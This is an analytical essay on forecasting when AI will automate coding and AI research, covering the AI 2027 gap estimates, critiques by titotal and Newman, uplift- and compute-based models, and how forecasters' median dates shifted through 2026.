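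Publishing guesses does let other people correct them. Kokotajlo's example is an analysis by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, which estimated that running transformative AI would take 100 million to 10 billion times as much computing power as running GPT-4. Kokotajlo found that number by reading the details, thought it was far too high, and had a productive argument with Sanders about it. He also mentions Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, which inspired much of the group's work. Correcting the model's estimates of some key inputs moved its median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

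Later results also rule out the two curves that reach a month and a half by mid-2026, since the best 80% horizon in late 2026 was probably no more than about ten hours. The other curves are still possible.

This kind of correction works much better when readers can find a mistake in the code or two numbers that contradict each other, as titotal did with Lifland's estimate for large codebases. Readers can't show that Lifland's 6 months for feedback loops should have been 18, because they have nothing to compare it with. The reply to titotal is therefore a good argument for publishing the gap sizes, but not evidence that they are accurate.

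The AI 2027 forecasters tried to estimate important quantities in several ways, but Newman found that they often could not, so the forecast became a chain of single guesses. He argued that confidence in the result should be much lower than confidence in any one step. For example, if a forecast needs seven independent steps to be right, and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all seven are right is only 48%.

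Errors in sizing the gaps matter less than errors in listing them, because the forecaster adds the sizes up and an estimate that is too long can offset one that is too short. (Newman's main example came from the companion takeoff forecast, which estimates the time from a superintelligent researcher to full superintelligence in a single passage.) But the errors offset each other only if they are largely independent. If the forecasters are too optimistic about AI in general, all seven estimates will be too short.

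### Gaps that overlap and steps that nobody listed

The forecaster has to subtract from each gap any progress that AI made on it while closing earlier ones. A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the forecasters forgot to make the subtraction, and each published median is really the time AI would need for that ability alone. If the list is complete, the true total *D* then lies between the largest gap and the sum:

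max(*g*₁, …, *g*₇) ≤ *D* ≤ *g*₁ + … + *g*₇

If AI makes progress on everything at once, the total is only as long as the largest gap:

| Forecaster | Largest gap (2024-months) | Sum of gaps | Most that overlap could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 18 | 42.5 | 58% |
| Jurkovic | 16 | 32.6 | 51% |
| FutureSearch | 18.3 | 74.6 | 75% |

This error could affect FutureSearch's later date the most, because its total is the sum of several large gaps. The forecasters tried to subtract the overlap, so the true effect should be much smaller than these limits.

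Hidden steps lengthen the forecast, with no upper limit. If AI needs another 20 months for an ability that nobody listed, and can't begin until it has closed the other gaps, the total grows by 20 months. Overlap could reduce Lifland's total to 18 months at the lowest, but hidden steps could extend it to decades.

Lifland gives a reason to expect a lot of overlap. In a reply to Newman, he argued that AI progress would be less "jagged", or uneven across kinds of work, than Newman thought. Coding is easier to automate than other work when tasks take a few hours, because a program can check the result. But coding projects that take months often have vague goals and may have no intermediate results that are easy to check. AI that can do such projects must therefore have learned to cope with vagueness and poor feedback, so Lifland expects it to learn other vague work soon after.

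Newman drew a different conclusion from the same argument. If a superhuman coder has to handle all this, it must be close to general intelligence, and companies have to build it without a superhuman coder's help. Lifland's point therefore supports making the late gaps in the list small, but also making the early ones larger. Lifland's estimates partly follow this pattern, since the time-horizon gap is by far his largest.

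A reader of the *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* worried that the time-horizon gap itself might contain hidden steps. Lifland had described long tasks as a loop in which AI divides up the work, attempts a part, and tries again or changes the plan if it fails. The reader objected that this description would also fit bacteria developing resistance to an antibiotic. The reader argued that people must have something bacteria lack, such as a memory or a way of learning during the task, and that AI might suddenly need it when tasks reach 12 hours, or 48.

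The 12-hour mark doesn't seem to have been a barrier, as the best models can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. AI didn't need a new ability to get this far, but the milestone requires month-long projects, which could still depend on an ability that no one has identified.

### Newman's objection from Amdahl's law

Newman's best-known objection concerns how much AI can speed up its own development. Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering about the effect of speeding up only part of a process. If part *i* takes a share *w*ᵢ of the time and becomes *s*ᵢ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

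*S* = 1 / (*w*₁/*s*₁ + *w*₂/*s*₂ + …)

Any part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole can get. If that part initially takes 1% of the time, the process can never run more than 100 times as fast, however fast the rest becomes.

Newman imagined that AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. In this example, AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives no real help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so they limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 100. Real AI research includes collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and Newman expected it to become more varied over time.

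AI 2027 assumes much larger speed-ups by the end of the story. The table shows how much of the work AI could leave at human speed at each milestone, if it did everything else instantly:

| Milestone | Assumed speed-up | Largest share left at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% |

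The objection is therefore strongest against the later milestones, which are outside the benchmarks-and-gaps model.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated it in their takeoff forecast. They argued that AI could more than double the pace of progress by choosing better experiments, even if each experiment took as long to run as before. Newman replied that this argument works when progress is the product of two factors, but not when it depends on many different activities. He also expected the ability to choose good experiments to arrive late.

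Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, changed Newman's mind by pointing out that each milestone describes AI's weakest relevant ability. A superhuman coder has to outperform research engineers at all of their engineering work, including whatever would otherwise hold it back, and a superhuman researcher has to outperform researchers at everything they do, so no activities are left at human speed. Even if AI were only as good as people at Newman's ten activities, it would do them 30 times faster, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000.

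In his follow-up, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached a milestone. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean only someone with that job title, rather than everyone whose work helps to improve a model. But the broader definition makes the milestones harder to reach, and he thought he might need to allow more time for them. He was now objecting to the sizes of the gaps rather than to the speed-ups.

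Newman wanted someone to list everything that goes into making a better model, so that the gaps could be sized properly. Lifland said the definition should cover whatever researchers and engineers at a company do to improve AI's research abilities, but probably not data collection. He had spent time listing the tasks early in the project and didn't think it had been very useful. He also pointed to a list by Epoch AI, but Newman objected that it covered only experiments and left out work such as creating datasets and building simulated environments for training. They didn't resolve this, which matters for the forecast because the gap sizes will leave out any activity that everyone overlooks.

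Greenblatt's reply also leaves the period *before* the superhuman coder unprotected. AI has not met the milestone yet, so some work still runs at human speed, but the simulation already has AI speeding up research. With the intended formula and Lifland's medians, the multiplier is 2.14 when AI has covered half of the progress. By Amdahl's law, AI must then be doing at least

1 − 1/2.14 ≈ 53%

of the work on AI software, and more if its own share takes any time. At that point in Lifland's sequence, AI can complete month-long projects in large codebases but can't yet manage without tests and clear instructions. It is doubtful that more than half of the work comes in that form. Better experiments could make up some of the difference, as Kokotajlo and Lifland argued, but AI at this stage may not be good at choosing them.

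Greenblatt also had reservations about the forecast. He thought AI 2027's speed-ups were too high and its estimates of how long people would take without AI were somewhat too long. These errors would partly cancel out, but overall he expected slower progress than in the story.

### When more parts make a forecast worse

titotal argued that a complicated model has to justify its complications, because otherwise its makers risk "smuggling in the answer you want". By titotal's count, the simpler time-horizon model has nine parameters and the benchmarks-and-gaps model adds about five more. METR's graph had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two different curves to those points, each with just three parameters, and both matched closely. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

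The option for accelerating growth shows how one assumption can fix the answer. Each doubling in these runs takes 10% less time than the last, so if the first takes *d* months, any number of doublings takes less than

*d* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = *d* / 0.1 = 10*d*

If each doubling is faster than the last, starting from the time-horizon model's median doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. This limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required horizon. A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which adds about 36 doublings. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median was 2035. The same limit applies to the time-horizon gap in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. With Lifland's midpoint of three months per doubling, accelerating progress closes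 the gap within 30 months, whether the milestone requires tasks that take a week or a century.

titotal accepted that a curve can break down outside the range it was meant for and still be useful within it, but wanted a better reason for choosing this one. Lifland conceded in the AI Futures Project's December reply that the original explanation was underdeveloped. He then defended acceleration more strongly than before, and said he should have given it more than a 45% chance. His argument is that AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition. The horizon can reach infinity with a finite amount of progress only if the doublings get easier.

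Much of the dispute comes from disagreement over what a time horizon measures. If it measures a task's inherent difficulty, an infinite horizon is absurd, since some tasks will always be too hard. Lifland measures the time people need, so AI with an infinite horizon only has to do whatever people can do. titotal still found the curve hard to believe. At the median inputs, AI would take about five weeks to go from tasks of 1,000 work-years to tasks of 10,000 work-years, which is too short a time for much new computing power, data or research.

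If AI does come to surpass people at everything, Lifland's argument makes it likely that growth in time horizons will accelerate at some point. It doesn't show that this will happen while horizons are between a few hours and a month, the range that matters for the time-horizon gap. Lifland and Jurkovic had said that this was unclear. The doubling time has stayed close to four months since early 2025, so there is no strong sign of acceleration yet.

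Lifland defends complexity in general by arguing that a forecaster should make a best guess about every relevant factor, because leaving one out amounts to guessing that it has no effect. Leaving out the feedback gap means assuming that AI needs no extra time before it can work without tests. That is almost certainly wrong, and even a rough estimate of 6 months is better than zero. Similarly, leaving out acceleration means giving it no chance. Lifland calculated that someone who ruled out acceleration but accepted his other choices should still see more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

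This defence works well for feedback, where everyone agrees that the difficulty exists and makes the date later. It is weaker for a part whose effect is uncertain or that duplicates another part, like the RE-Bench saturation date, which the group conceded the model might not need. Forecasters can find such parts by changing one assumption at a time and seeing how far the date moves. Lifland published several such tests in May 2025, and titotal considered them worth reading. Alternatively, forecasters can start with very few parts, as METR later did with an eight-parameter model.

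### The dispute over presentation

Many readers cared less about the model's faults than about how its makers had presented it. titotal didn't object to rough models or science-fiction stories, but thought AI 2027 had combined the two and promoted the result as rigorous research.

titotal's clearest example was a graph on the AI 2027 website that showed an accelerating time horizon and METR's data. Scott Alexander called a version of it AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo noted that a new model's result was consistent with it. The curve did not come from the simulation. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, whereas the model used 10%. The graph also left out the two oldest models and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. When Lifland compared the curve with simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that it wasn't representative,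 and he apologised.

Another reader said the technical details now looked like free parameters that the forecasters had adjusted until the results matched their intuitions. The reader still gave those intuitions some weight, but saw them as very different evidence from an extrapolated trend. Lifland replied that he had tried not to do this but probably had to some extent without meaning to, and he agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. In its defence, he said the model had changed both his timelines and Kokotajlo's, which would be odd if they had built it only to confirm what they already believed.

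Lifland also pointed out that the website called the scenario a "best guess" and described predicting superhuman AI as an impossible task. But he admitted that the timelines forecast had no prominent statement of how much it relied on the forecasters' choices. In June 2025 he was reluctant to add a warning, because he feared that readers outside his circle would dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He had also hoped that showing three different sets of results side by side would make this reliance clear. The disclaimer about intuitive judgement appeared six months later. It should have been there from the start, since most people who saw the graphs would never read the tables of estimates behind them.

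The group had advertised payments for people who found faults, and it gave $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, whose suggestions led to the May revision. In its first response to titotal, in June, the group said the critique would not significantly move the overall median. Kokotajlo and Lifland had not yet looked closely at titotal's section on AI speeding up research, but said the size of the effect seemed intuitively reasonable. That section later led them to the mistake in the speed-up formula, which moved the time-horizon model's median by about nine months. They had found the output of faulty code reasonable, so the forecasters' intuition is a weak check on a model's results.

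### Whether a flawed forecast helps with decisions

titotal's final advice was not to base life decisions on models like this one. People should look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI, and avoid anything that would go badly wrong if their expectations turned out to be false.

Lifland answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Law school, for example, has high costs now and benefits spread over a career, so it makes less sense if AGI is coming soon. A student who ignores the question has in effect assumed that AGI is far away. Lifland prefers to start with an explicit model and adjust it by intuition, and he has found the results far better than his earlier forecasts, which relied mostly on intuition. The AI Futures Project compares its work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can help an army prepare even though they can't predict a war.

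He agreed that plans should allow for extreme uncertainty, but found the advice hard to apply without numbers, because different readings of it lead to very different plans. Extreme uncertainty could mean that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, or it could mean giving some weight to the people at AI companies who expect it soon.

Some choices also have no safe compromise. One reader who works on AI governance pointed out that someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state politics immediately, while someone who expects it in 30 years might first build expertise in industry or a federal agency. Preparing for both could leave a person badly placed for either. The reader added that most people were doing nothing about AI, so titotal had directed the warning at the few who might be doing too much.

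How much the model's errors matter depends on the decision. Between April and December 2025, Lifland's estimate of the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. That drop probably gave a government deciding whether to prepare at all no reason to change course, but it would have changed the decision of a student willing to leave law school only if the chance were above 40%.

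## Other ways to account for the gap, and how the forecasts have fared

Forecasters can account for missing abilities without estimating a gap for each one. They can set a higher benchmark threshold, raise their estimate of the computing power AI will need, or use a measure of how much AI helps with real work, which already reflects whatever AI can't do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues have tried all three since April 2025, and during that time their forecasts moved later by years and then earlier again.

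### A higher threshold

In Lifland's simpler model from April 2025, the whole allowance is a twentyfold increase in the required time horizon, which adds 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months. His separate gaps, leaving out time horizon and cost and speed, come to nearly the same total:

3 + 6 + 1.4 + 1.7 + 5.5 = 17.6 months

The two figures agree less well than they seem to, because part of the twentyfold increase only corrects for METR's less expert human testers. The separate gaps don't need this correction, since their baseline is already top experts. If the correction is a factor of three, it accounts for 7 of the 19 months, leaving about 12 for missing abilities. Lifland also chose both sets of numbers, so a perfect match would show only that he was consistent.

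His 80% interval for the required horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years, a range of almost 14 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, AI would take more than five years to get from the bottom of the range to the top. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, AI would cross the range in about 13 months. The size of the allowance therefore depends on how fast the horizon is growing by then, which is disputed.

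### A requirement in effective compute

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier models with the AI Futures Model, whose first milestone is the automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is somewhat less demanding than the superhuman coder milestone, which also set fixed targets for speed and number of copies.

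The model measures AI capability in effective compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. The original version worked like this:

1. The forecaster chooses the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would have on METR's tasks.
2. The model uses the relationship between time horizons and effective compute to work out how much effective compute AI needs to reach that horizon.
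3. It then simulates the growth of effective compute, including the effects of more chips, more researchers and AI's help with research, until AI reaches the required amount.

Forecasters still account for abilities that benchmarks miss when they choose the horizon, and they can add a further gap after it. The main improvement is in the third step, where the December model calculates how research inputs turn into progress. The April 2025 simulation instead assumed that AI's help would grow along a fixed path between two guesses.

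The choice of horizon remained a serious problem. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They also say that people strongly disagree about how much the growth of time horizons will accelerate. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa showed that changing the one parameter that controls this acceleration could move the forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

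The measurements were also becoming less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The upper bound is 3.6 doublings above the lower, which is about 14 months of progress at four months per doubling.

### Coding uplift

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues preferred to forecast from coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work because of AI. If AI lets an engineer finish in one day what used to take two, the uplift is 2.

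An uplift forecast doesn't need a list of gaps because it is based on how much AI helps engineers in their actual jobs. If AI misunderstands a vague request, overlooks the company's existing code or writes something that a colleague has to fix, the engineer saves less time and the uplift is lower. Benchmark scores leave out these losses, so a forecaster who relies on benchmarks has to add time for them.

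An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecast extrapolates the part above 1. If *u* is the uplift now, *U* the uplift at the milestone and *D* the time in which uplift minus one doubles, the wait is

*t* = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. This gives

5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

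and an arrival date of May 2028. The required uplift matters less here than the required horizon does in the older method. The full AI Futures Model has a median of 32 instead of 20, which would delay Kokotajlo's date by less than four months.

The uplift today matters much more, and estimates of it differ widely. A METR trial found values between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks these are too low, because developers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's own staff, the geometric mean was 4. Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7 for all the labour in AI research, and Lifland and colleagues presume that his figure for coding alone would be higher. This table puts each estimate into the formula, starting in August 2026 and keeping Kokotajlo's other two inputs:

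| Estimate of uplift | Value | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, low end | 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| METR's trial, high end | 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Greenblatt, all research labour | 1.7 | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2 | May 2028 |
| Anthropic staff survey | 4 | September 2027 |

The dates span more than two and a half years. The formula can't produce a date from the result of METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, because an uplift below 1 means there is no speedup to double.

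The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model at the time, Mythos Preview, was well above the company's long-run trend. They also suspect that staff overestimate how much AI helps them. The estimated doubling time is still right if staff always report twice the true gain, but too short if they have been overestimating by more and more. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly.

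A forecast based on uplift still has a gap, because it assumes that the difficulties limiting uplift today will be overcome at the same rate until uplift reaches 20. By Amdahl's law, an uplift of 2 requires AI to take over at least half the work, and an uplift of 20 requires at least 95%. The last tasks to be automated may need the abilities AI has been slowest to acquire. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought it plausible that weaknesses in AI's reasoning about what is true, and in its alignment with what people want, would hold back coding automation in this way. Both already affect the past trend, but it could slow if AI improves on them less quickly than in technical skill.

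The August update added a third method based on revenue, which also reflects real usefulness because customers have to find AI worth paying for. The leading company's annual revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. This revenue threshold is harder to choose than an uplift threshold, since revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company has left to serve customers.

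All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo made his guesses before seeing the results and became a little more confident when they agreed. But a person's general sense of how close AI is can influence all his guesses, and Lifland had seen the result of the simple uplift calculation before choosing his uplift inputs.

### A model with eight parameters

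Kwa wrote METR's simpler model in about 15 hours in February 2026. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and does not use time horizons. It predicts *f*, the share of AI research and development that AI can do:

*f* = σ(*v* × (log(*C* × *S*) − log *E*))

Here σ is the logistic function, *C* is computing power and *S* is the efficiency of AI software, so *C* × *S* is effective compute. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and *v* sets how quickly further progress turns into further automation. The other two equations describe how software improves:

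*R* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

d*S*/d*t* = *R* × *S*^(1 − β)

*R* is research output and *L* is the number of human researchers. People work only on tasks that AI can't do, so as *f* rises they concentrate on fewer tasks and get through them faster. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly software improvements get harder to find.

The model accounts for all the missing abilities through *E* and *v*. If the remaining tasks need abilities that AI is slow to acquire, *v* is small, and each increase in capability automates only a little more of the work. Kwa guesses that effective compute must grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to raise *f* from 50% to 73%.

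A hand calculation shows how much depends on this guess. Kwa's range for *f* in January 2026 is 25 to 50%, with a midpoint of 37.5%. He has software efficiency growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If that pace continues and 1/*v* is 2.85, the middle of its range, the time until *f* reaches 99% is

2.85 × (ln(0.99/0.01) − ln(0.375/0.625)) / ln 13 ≈ 5.7 years

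This gives autumn 2031. The fastest automation in Kwa's range gives the end of 2028, and the slowest gives spring 2034. His simulation's median is late 2032, partly because growth in computing power and staff slows after 2029.

The 2032 date is for 99% automation, which means a 100-fold speed-up in labour, while Kokotajlo's 2028 date requires only a 20-fold speed-up. In the same hand calculation, *f* reaches 95%, which corresponds to 20-fold, in late 2029. At that threshold, the two forecasts are about a year and a half apart, even though Kwa's covers all of AI research and Kokotajlo's covers only coding.

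Kwa deliberately made some cautious assumptions, such as that AI never automates all of the work and that being very good at one task doesn't make up for being unable to do another. He still concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down. That is a strong conclusion to draw from variations on one family of models, and Kwa calls his inputs "basically educated guesses". He doubts that anyone could test the model on earlier data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

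The small number of inputs does make it clear what to measure. Kwa suggests estimating *f* from controlled trials, staff surveys or records of how people use coding agents. Researchers could estimate *v* by repeating such studies over time, or by giving older models the jobs people now give to newer ones. By contrast, no obvious measurement would correct Lifland's gap for specialization.

### Abilities as signals

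Some forecasters consider how their forecasts would change if AI acquired a particular ability, instead of adding time for it. In a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold. The experts' median estimate rose to 20.5%, and the superforecasters' to 18%, on the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month.

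Both groups thought that AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would not be very informative, because many of them already expected AI to saturate the benchmark by 2027. So, like Lifland and Jurkovic, they looked for evidence beyond the benchmark. But their probabilities show that they did not think a large acceleration would be likely even once AI could complete month-long projects. In the April 2025 forecast, AI with that ability would already have closed most of the gaps.

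### How the dates moved

These are the forecasters' overall medians, including their adjustments for factors outside the models. The milestone changes twice:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
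| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the models published with AI 2027. The group attributed this mostly to better modelling of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less to new evidence about AI. Lifland's median moved by only about two years, because he had already set it later than his April model's result to allow for mistakes.

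The next change came from evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists METR's larger set of tasks, results from new models, and shorter estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The update also mentions the rapid commercial success of AI coding tools, with Claude Code reaching $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release. (It gives Lifland's earlier median as early 2032, slightly different from the mid-2032 of December.)

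Kokotajlo also lowered his required 80% horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This is the clearest case of a forecaster reducing his allowance for missing abilities, but it had less effect than the faster trend. If the 80% horizon starts at one hour and doubles at a constant rate, it takes 12.6 doublings to reach three working years. Shortening each doubling from 5.5 months to 4 saves about 19 months, and lowering the requirement to one year saves another 6.

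In August, the new methods based on uplift and revenue moved both medians about half a year earlier. Halstead's median was January 2029. The 80% intervals were still very different, with Kokotajlo's ending in April 2030 and Lifland's in October 2070. From then on, the forecasters also assumed that AI development would go as fast as technically feasible. Some had assumed this before and others hadn't thought much about it, so the August dates aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

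### Progress compared with AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast from the scenario itself. They compare its quantitative predictions with events, estimate how fast progress has been relative to the scenario, and adjust the remaining dates to match. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, which takes a year in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

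The result depends on how one combines the predictions. Grouping them by category gave 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group revised its figure to 75% in July, as more data came in, and to a range of 70 to 90% in August. The scenario has coding automated in early 2027, about 21 months after its publication. At 75% of that pace, this would take 28 months, until August 2027.

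The predictions fared very differently, which a single overall pace doesn't show. The AI companies' revenue was somewhat behind the prediction in February but had overtaken it by the summer. The speed-up of AI research, which matters most for the forecast, was furthest behind, at about 17% of the predicted level. Part of that shortfall arose because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. Other predictions for mid-2026 failed, such as that China would have merged its AI projects into one national effort.

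### The November forecast

In November 2026, METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

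Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's figures to estimate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, equivalent to 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). By that estimate, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, though in February it had looked like the scenario's least accurate prediction. Even Kokotajlo's August model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

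The update forecasts a superhuman AI researcher. This milestone is harder than an automated coder, because a company would have to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It therefore requires research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
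|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up for each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's record of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

None of these methods adds time for a list of missing abilities. The earliest date deserves the least trust because it comes from rare runs of a model that had just failed, and Lifland and colleagues had not reached firm conclusions about why. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

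All the forecasters nevertheless concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Lifland had given only a 10% chance that even an automated coder would arrive before June 2027. The change is based largely on a single report about one company.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many people were correcting for having ignored earlier signs, and warns that small differences in acceleration can shift the dates a lot.

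In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration, in which case AI deserves less of the credit. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but became less comfortable with them. He also points out that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028, but AI might need data from other fields that automated AI researchers can't quickly collect. METR's report gives readers who already expected such a bottleneck no reason to change their minds.

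### Whether the 2025 gaps were too large or too small

The changes in the forecast dates are weak evidence about the gap sizes. In December 2025 the forecasters moved their dates later because they expected less help from AI. In 2026 they moved them earlier, mostly because AI was improving faster and seemed to be helping more. If progress doubles in speed, a gap correctly estimated at 18 months at the 2024 pace would take 9 calendar months.

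This can be tested with Lifland's April 2025 inputs. In his simulation, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up requires software research to go 2.4 times as fast. With the speed-up formula he intended, software research reaches that pace when AI has covered about 56% of the distance from RE-Bench saturation to the superhuman coder. The remaining 44% would take a little over seven months, so the superhuman coder would arrive around June 2027. If AI caused only half of Anthropic's acceleration, as Tadepalli's argument might suggest, the same calculation puts the arrival in October 2027.

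These dates are close to the November forecasts, but the first half of the same path does not match the benchmark results. Lifland's inputs imply that AI would take almost 19 months to cover the first 56%, so RE-Bench would have been saturated around April 2025. The best scores at that time were close to the human median of 0.66, far below 1.5. Either AI speeds up research much more at a given level of ability than Lifland assumed, or the estimate of 1.7 is too high. In either case, the acceleration does not show that AI has closed the gaps early.

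The benchmark half of the method did fairly well. Epoch AI judged the median survey forecasts for 2025 to be basically right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, while the forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low.

The best evidence about the gaps comes from work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents and where the agents are still unreliable. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

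A success rate of 46% suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours on real work. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week, roughly 15 times as long. So if OpenAI's agents were about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, Lifland's twentyfold allowance was about right at this success rate.

The difference is larger when AI has to be reliable. At 80% success, Naam calculated that benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as real-work horizons for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which is 5.0 and 5.4 doublings. Lifland allows for 4.3 doublings, so these ratios would add another three to five months at his pace. Naam's comparison with the strongest model available in September gives a ratio of 133 and implies that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work was about 12 minutes. That ratio is less useful for measuring the gap because it compares different models. Naam also discusses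 the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make AI look less reliable than it is.

METR's newest tests of judgement also suggest that the allowance for poor feedback was not too large. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, Kinniment and colleagues described the capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" in their paper's title.

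On this evidence, Lifland's allowance of 17.6 months for the gaps other than time horizon and cost was roughly right or somewhat too short, and Jurkovic's 8.1 months for the same gaps was probably too short. FutureSearch's 48.4 months, based on its published medians, can't be ruled out. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, the difference between benchmarks and real work will keep widening, and an allowance based on today's ratio will be too small by the time AI reaches the milestone.
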